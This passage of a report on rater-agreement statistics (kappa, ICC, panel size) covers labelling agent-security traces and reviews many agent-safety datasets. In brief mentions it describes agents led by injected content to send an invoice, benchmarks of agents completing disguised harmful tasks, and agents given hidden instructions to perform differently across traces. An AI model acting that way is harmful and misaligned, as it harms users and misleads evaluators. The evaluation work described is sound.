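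The formula relies on large samples of both items and raters, and Gwet's simulations start at five raters. With five raters and 50 subjects, 95% intervals that accounted for the sampling of raters contained the true kappa 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the narrower intervals that ignored it. The simulated raters were all equally skilled, which made the test easier. For a panel of three, it is safest to treat the wider interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

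### Item, rater and residual error

To estimate how much experts differ, statisticians split each rating into parts. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, use the standard two-way model for studies in which the same people rate every item:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual error

Suppose engineers score the severity of each attack from 0 to 10. The item effect is how severe an attack is compared with the average attack. The rater effect is how strict an engineer is compared with the average engineer. Everything else goes into the residual error, including an engineer's own views, such as scoring data leaks high and deleted files low. When each engineer scores each attack only once, nobody can separate these views from careless mistakes.

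The model gives two versions of the intraclass correlation:

agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

If the item variance is 4 and the rater and residual variances are 1 each, the agreement ICC is 0.67 and the consistency ICC is 0.80. Which one to use depends on how the scores will be used, according to *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2022). A team that ranks attacks to decide which to fix first needs consistency, since an engineer who adds a point to every score does not change the order, but a team that calls someone in at night for every score above 7 needs agreement.

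Fleiss' kappa nearly equals the ICC from a simpler, one-way model, as Fleiss, Nee and Landis showed in *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets* (1979). This model has no rater effect, so it treats the raters of an item as interchangeable and counts differences in their strictness as error.

The two-way model can also fail to identify a rater who disagrees with the others. The loner in the example answered yes on 11 traces, as often as the two colleagues, so the loner's rater effect is zero and all the disagreement goes into the residual. A security team with three engineers should therefore publish the agreement for each of the three pairs as well as an ICC.

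### What three people reveal about the spread between experts

Suppose three engineers score the same large set of attacks, and their average scores are 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.50 points, which estimates how much engineers in general differ in strictness.

If rater effects follow a normal distribution and the averages contain no measurement error, the uncertainty of this estimate depends only on the number of raters, R. If s is the estimated standard deviation and σ is the true one, (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For three raters, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.051 to 7.38. The 95% confidence limits for σ are therefore s × √(2/7.38) = 0.52s and s × √(2/0.051) = 6.3s.

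| Raters | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
| 30 | 0.80 × estimate | 1.3 × estimate |

For the three engineers, the interval runs from 0.26 to 3.2 points. At the lower end, who scores an attack makes little difference, while at the upper end one engineer could easily give a 5 where another gives an 8. Real averages also contain some error from the choice of traces, so the uncertainty is slightly greater than the table suggests.

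Three engineers form three pairs, but each engineer belongs to two of them, so the pairs are not three separate measurements of how well experts agree. On a yes/no question, if we know whether the first engineer agrees with the second and with the third, we also know whether the second and third agree with each other. Similarly, the 45 pairs formed by ten engineers come from a sample of ten people.

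Experts sometimes differ on principle rather than by degree. In the email example, the agent sent the invoice but failed to delete the message, and an engineer either counts that as a successful attack or does not. Suppose all three engineers count it. If a share s of the profession takes the other view, a random panel of three will miss that view with probability (1 − s)³, which stays above 5% until s reaches 63%. A majority of engineers could therefore disagree with a unanimous panel. Lowering the limit on s from 63% to 10% would take 29 engineers who all hold the same view.

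Uncertainty about the spread between raters also makes the agreement ICC uncertain. Mondal and colleagues compared seven ways of calculating a 95% interval for the ICC, using simulated studies with two to eight raters and 20 to 100 participants. The results depended a lot on the ratio of rater variance to residual variance. Only the generalized confidence interval contained the true ICC between 94% and 96% of the time in every scenario. With two raters and a high ratio, four of the other methods contained it less than 70% of the time. When the true ICC was 0.7 and the ratio was 1 or more, every method's intervals were at least 0.2 wide on average.

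Adding participants does not always narrow the interval enough. With five raters, an ICC of 0.7 and a ratio of 2, the average interval stays 0.42 or 0.46 wide, depending on the method, even with unlimited participants. With ten raters, about 150 participants are enough for a width of 0.3.

The same reasoning gives limits for a panel of three. Unlimited traces would fix the item and residual variances exactly and leave only the rater variance uncertain. Putting the chi-squared limits into the formula for the agreement ICC gives these intervals around an estimate of 0.7:

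| Raters | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 to 0.71 | 0.10 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.34 to 0.77 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.78 |

The number of raters hardly affects the upper limits for the ICC, but it does affect the lower limits. Three raters may seem about equally strict even if strictness varies widely across their profession, and in that case the ICC would be low.

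Mondal and colleagues expect the ratio to be below 1 in many applications. In their example, 16 midwives measured 145 fetal heart rates with a handheld device, giving a ratio of 0.09 and an ICC of 0.735 (interval 0.68 to 0.78). Counting heartbeats depends less on personal standards than judging the severity of an attack does, so a security team should not assume a ratio that low. For planning, Mondal and colleagues recommend assuming the highest plausible ratio and the lowest plausible ICC. Their methods assume normally distributed scores, and a four-level severity scale fits that assumption poorly.

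### Colleagues are not a random sample

All these calculations treat the three engineers as a random draw from a larger group. Statisticians call such raters random, and call raters fixed if the study includes everyone whose ratings matter to it. A fixed panel has no sampling error from raters, so its intervals are narrower.

Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. A repeat of the study would probably use other people, they say, so the raters are a sample even if some researchers treat them as fixed because they used whoever was available. They apply the same argument to judges of the US Supreme Court, because the court's membership changes, if slowly, and other candidates exist. Parents who rate their own child are different because nobody could replace them. But an ICC is meant for drawing conclusions about a larger group of raters,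 and in that case there is no larger group.

Gwet is more permissive and allows the narrower interval when researchers are interested only in the raters who took part. That can suit a company while the same three engineers review every alert, but it does not suit a dataset that outsiders will use to train or test their own systems.

However, treating colleagues as random raters does not make them a random sample. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that convenience samples can prevent any generalisation to the wider group, and advise against using them. Three engineers from one security team have often had the same training and handled the same incidents. They may also share a rule, for example that an attack counts only if data left the network. Their differences show how much engineers vary within the team but not how much teams differ from one another, and this would still be true with thirty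 engineers from the same office.

Recruiting the three engineers from three different employers helps with this problem, because the estimated spread then includes differences between employers. The sample is still tiny, and the factor of 6.3 still applies.

Discussion can make raters judge alike, as colleagues might, even if they have never worked together. Ten Hove and colleagues find that comparing ratings helps explain why raters differ, but, as with adjudication, the ICC must come from the ratings given beforehand. If a panel needs training, it should practise on traces that do not count towards the agreement figure, and publish the rules it settled on so that another panel can apply them.

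### The reliability of a panel average

So far the question has been how well one engineer's label predicts another's. Many datasets instead publish a combined label, such as the average of three severity scores. Averaging leaves the item variance unchanged but divides the error variance by the number of raters, provided their errors are independent:

reliability of the average = item variance / (item variance + error variance/R)

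Let S be the reliability of a single rater. As shares of the total variance of a single rating, the item variance is S and the error variance is 1 − S. The expression becomes S/[S + (1 − S)/R], and multiplying top and bottom by R gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = R × S / [1 + (R − 1) × S]

If single-rater reliability is 0.66, the three engineers' combined ratings have a reliability of 1.98/2.32 = 0.85. If it is 0.45, the combined reliability is 1.35/1.90 = 0.71. Five raters would raise these figures to 0.91 and 0.80. With a single-rater reliability of 0.45, reaching 0.90 would take eleven raters.

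Uncertainty in the single-rater figure carries over to the result. For the panel with the loner, the single-rater interval for engineers in general is 0.40 to 0.92, which becomes 0.67 to 0.97 for averages of three raters.

The formula overstates how well a team's ratings represent those of other experts when the team shares opinions that other teams do not. Suppose that such opinions about particular traces account for a tenth of the total variance. The engineers would still measure a single-rater reliability of 0.66 and calculate 0.85 for their average, because within the team the shared opinions look like real differences between traces. But the correlation between their average and that of a similar panel from another team would be only 0.56/(0.66 + 0.34/3) = 0.72.

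The formula also does not apply to majority votes, which can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose three engineers are each right 95% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and label a set in which half the attacks succeeded. The formula gives 0.93 for the average of their yes/no labels, while the kappa between two such panels' majority votes is 0.97. Voting works well here because the errors are occasional and independent, but it hardly helps when engineers in general disagree about a trace. If 60% of engineers would call a trace a successful attack, two random engineers agree on it 52% of the time, and the majority votes of two random panels of three agree 54% of the time.

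A study of search engines provides real ratings to compare with the formula. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid contractors graded how well documents answered a query, on a scale from 0 to 4. Three contractors reviewed each comparison of two result lists, so each of the 2,268 documents received at least three grades. The ICC was 0.572 for a single grade and 0.802 (interval 0.778 to 0.823) for the panel average. From the single-grade ICC, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.800 for three raters.

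This confirms the arithmetic more than the theory, because both ICCs come from the same variance estimates. Schmidt and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.773 with a second, independent panel, which is close to the predicted value.

Their figure of 0.802 is better evidence about other raters than a panel of three could provide, because different trios graded different documents. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the one-way model for this design, which counts differences between raters as error, so the ICC applies to a new trio from the same pool. No single annotator has much influence on agreement either. Leaving out any one of them gives a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.554 and 0.581, whereas leaving out the engineer who disagrees with the other two would raise that panel's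 kappa from 0.66 to 1. The pool is still limited, because one organisation arranged the recruitment and the team in charge could exclude people for agreeing too little with the others, and excluded one annotator.

A security team could copy this design without paying for more labels. Three engineers who each label 100 traces produce 300 labels in 75 hours. Ten engineers who each label 30 traces, with three engineers on every trace, produce the same number in the same time. The team would measure each engineer's strictness less precisely from 30 traces than from 100, but it would sample ten engineers instead of three. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend such incomplete designs as a practical way to share the work, and report that these designs also estimate the ICC more accurately.

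## What happens when the panel is drawn again

In theory, three engineers can give a misleading picture of how well engineers in general agree. If researchers have more than three raters, they can check this by comparing every possible panel of three. They can also repeat the task with new people. Few have done either with agent attacks, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of labelling.

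### Ten panels from five obstetricians

The five obstetricians who classified 20 fetal heart recordings are an invented example, which Vanbelle and colleagues took from an earlier paper by Grant. The table groups the ten pairs by how often they agreed:

| Observed agreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | B and D |
| 0.90 | A and B, C and D |
| 0.85 | A and C, A and D, B and C |
| 0.60 | A and E |
| 0.50 | B and E |
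| 0.45 | C and E, D and E |

For the panel of A, B and C, observed agreement is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.85)/3 = 0.87. If E replaces C, it falls to (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.67. Fleiss' kappa also depends on how many recordings each obstetrician called abnormal. A and B each called 6 abnormal, C called 9, D called 7 and E called 12.

| Panel | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.78 |
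| A, B, D | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| A, C, D | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| A, B, C | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| A, B, E | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| A, C, E | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| A, D, E | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| B, D, E | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B, C, E | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Of the ten panels of three, the four without E are all well above the 73% average for all five obstetricians, and the six with E are all well below it. On the Landis and Koch scale, obstetricians rating the same recordings would get anything from "slight" to "substantial" agreement, depending on which three were available.

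The usual confidence interval does not account for this, because it allows only for a different choice of recordings. For A, B, C and D together, the 95% interval for observed agreement is 0.78 to 0.99, which excludes the full group's 0.73.

E differs from the others in more than strictness. C called 9 of the 20 recordings abnormal and E called 12. If E only had a lower threshold, E would have flagged C's nine and three more, and the two would have agreed on 17 recordings. They agreed on 9, slightly fewer than expected by chance, so asking E to be more lenient would not solve the problem. The table also cannot show whether E is the one misreading the recordings.

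Real security specialists varied less in *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). Five penetration testers labelled 4,897 agent tool calls, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. Panels of three drawn from these five would have had average pairwise kappas of 0.58 to 0.72.

### Two panels at one company

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) built a dataset of agent traces and had two separate panels of three people check it. The dataset was for testing LLM judges, which are language models that label traces in place of a person. Each item was a pair of traces in which an AI agent handled the same customer-service task for an airline, a bank, a shop or a telecoms company. The agent had hidden instructions to do better in one trace than in the other. Raters chose the better trace on one criterion (friendliness, clarity or whether the agent solved the customer's problem)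 and could not declare a tie.

Three of the six raters were software engineers and three were computer science researchers. All six had experience building language-model agents or using them to write software. They all worked at the same company as Chang and colleagues, four as interns. Each panel judged its own 75 pairs of traces.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous choices | 44 of 75 | 33 of 75 |
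| Observed agreement | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cohen's kappa, each pair of raters | 0.63, 0.41, 0.32 | 0.34, 0.27, 0.12 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 95% interval for alpha | 0.29 to 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.38 |

Because the traces appeared in random order, neither answer was rare, so low prevalence cannot explain these figures. If Chang and colleagues had hired only one panel, they would have reported an alpha of either 0.45 or 0.24. With only two raters, they could have reported a kappa from 0.12 to 0.63.

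The gap of 0.21 is weaker evidence of a difference between the panels than it looks. Judging by the two intervals, its standard error is about 0.11, so it falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The panels also judged different traces, and panel 2 may have had the harder ones. Both panels would have had to judge at least some of the same pairs to separate a difference between the panels from a difference in how hard the traces were.

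Raters also said whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. When two raters on the same panel were both certain, they still chose different traces 22% of the time (39 of 176 comparisons), so a team cannot assume that its engineers agree when they feel certain.

The majority votes of the panel with lower agreement were about as good as the other panel's. After an automatic filter removed doubtful items, 57 pairs remained for each panel. Panel 1's majority picked the trace with the better instructions in 49 pairs, and panel 2's did so in 47. But friendliness and clarity are partly matters of taste, so these figures don't transfer directly to judging whether an attack succeeded.

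### Repeating a task with new raters

*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) examined nine datasets that researchers had labelled more than once, mostly with online crowd workers. In one task, workers read 20 reviews of fashion items and chose whether each described a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Five groups of at least 68 people did this a week apart, and nobody took part twice. Alpha for the five groups was 0.41, 0.33, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.36.

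The reviews were the same each time, so the choice of items cannot explain why alpha halved between the first group and the fourth. Each group had so many raters that a few unusual people probably do not explain it either. The groups probably differed as a whole, for example because different kinds of people were looking for work when each group was recruited. Formulas that treat raters as independent draws from one pool do not allow for this. A security team faces the same risk if it recruits all its raters at once or through one contact.

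Agreement also varied with the raters' location. Two raters selected the emotions they saw in each short video of faces. The agreement coefficient was 0.50 in Budapest, 0.25 in Mexico City, 0.23 in Kuala Lumpur and 0.13 in an international pool.

Inel and colleagues also drew smaller panels from the full groups to find out how many raters are needed for a stable alpha. For each panel size from three upwards, they picked raters at random for every item, calculated alpha, and repeated this 100 times. They accepted the smallest size at which the standard deviation of alpha was not significantly above 0.01.

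| Task | Items | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this concept relevant to the video? | 969 | 6 |
| The same for events, people or places only | 208 to 234 | 11 or 12 |
| The same for organisations only | 59 | 14 |
| Classify a product review | 20 | about 90 |
| Classify a tweet about a crisis | 20 | 85 to 95 |

Inel and colleagues suggest that the organisations task needed more raters because it was harder. The main reason for the overall pattern is probably the number of items, since the fewer items a task had, the more raters it needed. The tweets task supports this explanation, because it had the highest agreement in the table, with alphas of 0.59 to 0.72, yet needed about as many raters as the reviews task.

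These numbers should not alarm a team of three, because a standard deviation of 0.01 is a very strict target. The choice of 100 traces alone gives the three engineers' kappa a standard error of 0.094. However, the method also understates how much fixed panels differ. It picks new raters for every item, so someone like obstetrician E never sits on a panel for the whole task, and the differences between panels partly average out.

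Combined labels were much more stable than individual ones. For the 969 video concepts, alpha was between 0.40 and 0.44, but the share of the 15 raters who chose each concept had a rank correlation of 0.90 between repetitions. With a single-rater reliability of 0.42, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a similar value for 15 raters, 15 × 0.42/(1 + 14 × 0.42) = 0.92, but only 0.68 for panels of three.

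### When any pair would do

Small panels do sometimes give consistent results. Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems*, asked 13 engineers and scientists at Booking.com to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each of 41 software practices contributes to each of 29 aspects of quality, such as readability or fairness. The raters had first attended a workshop with a lecture, exercises and a quiz.

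Chouliaras and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for all 78 pairs of their 13 raters. When only identical scores counted as agreement, the average kappa was 0.40 and the standard deviation only 0.043, so most pairs would have had a kappa between about 0.3 and 0.5. When scores one level apart also counted, the average was 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.05. Kappa varies much more among the invented obstetricians, from −0.08 to 0.89.

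Chouliaras and colleagues concluded that two people could replace the large group, and had two people score 80 practices from published lists. This provides a rough test of their conclusion:

| | Average pair, 41 practices | Standard deviation between pairs | New pair, 80 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 73.6% | 1.4 points | 63.5% |
| Within one level | 86.4% | 1.7 points | 94.5% |

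The share of identical scores was seven standard deviations below its earlier average, and the share within one level was almost five above its own. The small spread between pairs on one set of practices was a poor guide to how a pair would score another set. A security team that finds its engineers interchangeable on email attacks should check again before relying on two of them for attacks through a web browser.

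One pair's scores also cannot replace the group's, even if all pairs agree to a similar degree. A kappa of about 0.4 for every pair means that any two raters disagree often. This matters less when scores are added up, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out. Chouliaras and colleagues added up scores over all the practices to find which aspects of quality the practices cover best. When they randomly changed the scores by up to one level, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. But errors do not cancel out when a team has to decide whether one particular attack succeeded.

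### More traces or more labels per trace

Suppose a team can pay for 300 labels. Three engineers can each label the same 100 traces, or divide 300 traces among themselves and label each one once. Researchers who have studied this choice disagree about which is better, largely because they want to estimate different things.

For an average, such as the share of attacks that succeed, more traces are better. If N traces each receive K labels and the raters' errors are independent, the variance of the average is:

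variance = item variance/N + error variance/(N × K)

With a fixed budget of B = N × K labels, the variance of the estimated rate becomes (K × item variance + error variance)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. In the running example, 11% of the engineers' labels were yes. The 95% margin around that figure is ±5.4 percentage points with three labels on each of 100 traces, and would be ±3.5 points with one label on each of 300 traces.

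Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found the same for rankings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems on 181 documents, with three translators per document. Riley and colleagues drew subsets of these ratings to simulate repeated studies, and measured the probability that a second study would put systems in the same order wherever the first found a significant difference. Rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

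They found a larger benefit from having one translator rate every system's version of a document. Rankings were much more stable than when they assigned versions freely, and for translations into German the probability of a stable ranking roughly doubled. A strict translator then lowers every system's score by a similar amount, so the order changes less. A security team comparing two agents could do the same by giving both agents' traces of the same attack to the same engineer.

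In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that spending a fixed budget on more ratings per item, in some cases as many as 100, made it easier to detect a difference between two AI models. They simulated tests of the models against human ratings, using distributions fitted to data on toxic comments and offensive tweets. One model matched the human ratings as well as possible and the other was slightly worse. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance.

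The reason is their main metric, the absolute difference between a model's average response to an item and the average human rating. Suppose people's ratings and the models' responses both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the better model's true average matches people's while the worse model's is off by 0.2. With one rating and one response per item, the expected errors are 1.13 for the better model and 1.14 for the worse one, because random variation hides almost the whole difference. With 25 of each, they are 0.23 and 0.28. If 2,500 ratings are available, collecting 25 on each of 100 items therefore reveals a difference that collecting one on each of 2,500 items would probably miss.

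When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Small changes in an item's average rarely change which model is closer to it, so extra ratings add little. The preferred design therefore changed with the metric, even on the same data.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) also found, for five datasets with categorical labels, that collecting more ratings per item was better than rating more items. Both studies treated every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, one person rates many items and brings the same opinions to all of them.

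Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this assumption. In one of their datasets, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. They resampled these people in two ways, drawing either new raters for each conversation or one set of raters for all of them. Keeping the same raters made it harder to show that one model was better. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When they made the models more alike, 25,000 ratings were enough to show a difference with new raters for each conversation, but 50,000 were not enough with the same raters throughout.

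When the same people rated each batch of 20 toxic comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. An evaluation that ignores who gave each label can therefore look far more conclusive than it is.

The best number of ratings per item also depended on the data. For accuracy against the most common human label, it was 40 for the safety conversations, 100 for a dataset on offensive language from 21 countries, and 1 for the toxic comments. Each was the number tested that gave the lowest p-value, so the exact numbers mean little, but they vary too widely to support a general recommendation.

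| Study | What the labels are for | Better use of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Ranking systems by average score | More items |
| Homan and colleagues | Distance from the average human rating | More ratings per item |
| Homan and colleagues | Share of items on which a model is closer | More items |
| Pandita and colleagues (2026) | Accuracy against the most common human label | Depends on the dataset |

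None of these studies used labels of agent attacks. People legitimately differ on what is offensive, so the spread of ratings is itself worth measuring. When a question has one right answer, such as whether an invoice left the company, extra labels mainly help to correct mistakes. Severity lies somewhere in between. Translation quality may be the closest comparison, since trained professionals judge it by detailed guidelines. However, Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not hold for other tasks and that they did not study how to measure the absolute quality of a single system.

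A team that labels every trace only once cannot measure agreement. It could instead have all three engineers label, for example, 50 traces and divide another 150 between them. This takes 300 labels, the same as having all three label 100 traces, but covers 200 traces. The margin on kappa widens from about ±0.18 to ±0.26. The team should choose the 50 shared traces at random and mix them in with the rest, so that the engineers don't label them more carefully than the others.

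## Agreement reported in agent-security datasets

Agent-security studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely repeat a panel, but many publish an agreement figure for their raters. The kappas range from about 0 to 1, and most come from two raters. Panels of three security engineers are hard to find. Chang and colleagues used panels of three that included software engineers, but those panels judged customer service. Caldwell and colleagues used five penetration testers.

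The closest match, *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from ordinary web security and deals with web attack payloads, the strings that attackers send to a website to exploit it. Three raters gave scores for accuracy, completeness and sensitivity, along with a total. Each pair's kappa for the total score was between 0.22 and 0.41 at first, and between 0.93 and 0.97 after the raters had calibrated their scoring.

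A fourth expert then checked the scores. The ICC for this check was 0.85 on the main dataset and 0.59 on a second dataset, where the calibrated scores had ICCs of 0.72 and 0.74 in the two batches. The paper also reports a kappa of 1 for 28 samples that had no settled yes/no label at first, and warns that such a figure reflects convergence on disputed cases. The first three experts could have published a kappa of about 0.3 or about 0.95, depending on when they calculated it.

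### Three students and a finished answer key

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, built a dataset of 1,000 synthetic agent traces, 503 of them safe and 497 unsafe. Each unsafe trace also has a label for the source of the risk (8 options), for what the agent did wrong, which they call the failure mode (14 options), and for the resulting harm (10 options). Three computer science graduate students who research agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe traces. Li and colleagues compared each student's answers with the dataset's final labels:

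| Label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 41 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 84.7% |
| Failure mode | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 67.3% |
| Harm | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 84.7% |

All three students did worst on failure mode, by 12 to 26 percentage points. These figures measure how often each student matched an answer key, not how often the students agreed with one another. On failure mode, 49 of their 150 answers differed from the key. If those 49 answers were on different traces, average pairwise agreement was 35%. If the students missed the same traces and chose the same wrong labels, it was as high as 92%. If their misses were independent, it would be between 45% and 56%. Publishing the 150 answers would show the actual agreement.

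The answer key came from a different process. A generator planned each trace around a chosen risk, and five members of the author team, also graduate students, then checked the resulting labels. Two of them reviewed each trace, and a third settled disagreements. They changed the safe/unsafe verdict on 5 traces and made 165 changes to the finer labels.

| Label | Changed in the audit | Students' mismatch with the final label |
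|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 13% | 15% |
| Failure mode | 13% | 33% |
| Harm | 7% | 15% |

The auditors changed failure-mode labels about as often as risk-source labels, but the students, who chose labels themselves, disagreed with the answer key more than twice as often on failure mode as on risk source. This is probably because several failure modes often fit the same trace, so an auditor leaves a defensible label in place even when someone labelling from scratch might pick another. A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence that a new panel would choose the same labels.

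### Experts who start from a suggested label

Suggested labels also make it harder to interpret the highest agreement reported by a panel of agent-safety experts. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents OASIS, a set of 435 tasks that test whether agents still refuse harmful work when the request hides its purpose. Six experts, each with at least three years' experience in areas such as AI safety and red teaming, reviewed the tasks. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 on whether a task was plausible and 0.82 on whether each step in it was harmful.

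The steps were tool calls that a language model had proposed for the task, not traces of real runs. For each step, the experts saw a preliminary harm label from an automated classifier or baseline model and confirmed or corrected it. Three raters who accepted every suggested label would have a kappa of 1. On the plausibility question, experts also had a reason to call tasks reasonable, because they had to write a justification if they called one unreasonable.

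Training probably raised agreement too. The experts practised on about a tenth of the tasks and discussed their differences, and only those who reached a set level of agreement with the lead annotators went on to the main work. Their guidelines settled many borderline cases in advance. For example, looking up someone's public profile counts as harmless even if a later step uses it for phishing, while creating an account in that person's name to deceive others counts as harmful.

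That is a sensible way to produce consistent labels, and a team that adopts the same guidelines and training might do as well. The kappas are much weaker evidence of how well experts would agree without that preparation. Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they do not say how many steps the 0.82 is based on or whether they calculated it before settling disagreements. They say in one place that all six experts annotated every task, and in another that at least three reviewed each one. The experts spent just over 200 hours in total, which is about nine minutes per review if three experts reviewed each task, or under five minutes if all six did.

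### Two raters with the same evidence

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to test software that reconstructs an attack from an agent's logs. Two raters labelled 126 cases from five agent systems without seeing the software's output or the result the test designers expected. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for the outcome and 0.74 for the layer of defence that mattered most.

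The codebook helped the raters a lot. A policy written before each run stated which actions the agent was allowed to take, and the raters chose among seven defined outcomes. For instance, a forbidden action counts as an executed attack if the agent completes it and as an attempted attack if the agent tries and fails. Under rules like these, the attack on the email assistant would probably count as executed, because the invoice went out.

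Ying and colleagues report that the first two raters disagreed at least once on 22 of 126 cases (17.5%), which a third rater resolved. That count must leave out some differences over the links between events, which the raters also marked in each trace. Their answers on the links overlapped by 0.820 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they had agreed completely on the other 104 cases, the average would be at least 104/126 = 0.825, even with no overlap on the 22. The 17.5% may refer only to some of the labels.

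Ying and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the kappas. If the 22 cases include every disagreement about the outcome, the kappa for the outcome has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does give intervals for its agreement figures. The dataset contains 700 moments from real phone use at which an agent's next action matters, such as a page that requires payment before a download. Two product-operations professionals judged whether a model's action was safe, unsafe or of no use either way, without seeing which model had produced it, the reference label or each other's answers. Before adjudication, kappa was 0.78 (interval 0.69 to 0.87) for 158 representative actions and 0.75 (0.57 to 0.91) for 40 borderline ones.

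Tang and colleagues resampled whole cases, so actions by different models at the same moment stayed together. This grouping made little difference to the interval, which would run from about 0.70 to 0.87 without it. The borderline cases seem barely harder than the others, but with only 40 of them, a kappa 0.2 lower could go undetected.

### When raters find different attacks

In all these studies, the raters were given items that had already been identified. In *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), two raters also had to find the items. They reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and recorded every distinct attack and safeguard they found. The table gives three of the agreement figures, all from before adjudication. The intervals are approximate and were calculated for this report using the two-rater formulas described earlier.

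| Question | Items | Agreement | Kappa | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight classes does the attack belong to? | 159 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Which part of the system does the safeguard act on? | 154 | 41% | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| Does the source contain evidence about attacks? | 98 | 89% | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.59 |

The last row shows how a rare answer can lower kappa even when agreement is high. An agreement of 89% and a kappa of 0.28 imply chance agreement of 84%, so both raters must have given one answer to nearly every source. If it was a yes/no question and both raters used the rare answer equally often, each gave it to about 8.5% of sources, and when one rater gave it, the other did too only about a third of the time. The raters agreed 99% of the time on whether a source has an empirical component, but kappa was about 0.

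For the safeguard question, chance agreement was only about 6%, so low prevalence cannot explain the kappa of 0.37. The raters chose different answers for most safeguards.

The kappa of 0.75 for attack class covers only attacks that both raters recorded. One rater found 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists. The raters gave the same class to 125 of those 164, or 76%. If an attack that only one rater recorded counts as a disagreement, agreement falls to 34%. Truong-Le and colleagues state that their figures do not measure agreement on which attacks exist.

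Security engineers face this problem when they must find the harmful steps in a long trace before classifying them. A team can avoid it by defining the items in advance, for example by asking for one label per tool call. If the team lets raters find the items, it should report how many they found in common.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), two researchers used a fixed list to classify 303 job adverts from a website where AI agents can hire people. Kappa was 0.86 (interval 0.79 to 0.93) for whether an advert was relevant to security and 0.81 (0.73 to 0.89) for the type of abuse. Both figures are high, but the first is inconsistent with the published counts.

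Mehta and Deshkumar report 24 disagreements about relevance among 303 adverts. That many disagreements cannot give a kappa above 0.84, even if half the labels were "relevant". At most 52 adverts ended up as relevant, which lowers the maximum to about 0.76. The disagreement count and the reported kappa may come from different stages of the work. A two-by-two table of the original labels would have made the error easy to find.

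### Intervals for two studies of repaired code

Two studies from Tampere University publish full tables of counts that are enough to calculate the missing intervals. Both examine agents that repair security flaws in software and sometimes deliver code that passes its tests but is still vulnerable. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes these silent failures, and *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the step at which each repair went wrong. In both studies, two people independently judged whether a suspicious repair was still vulnerable, partly fixed or a false alarm.

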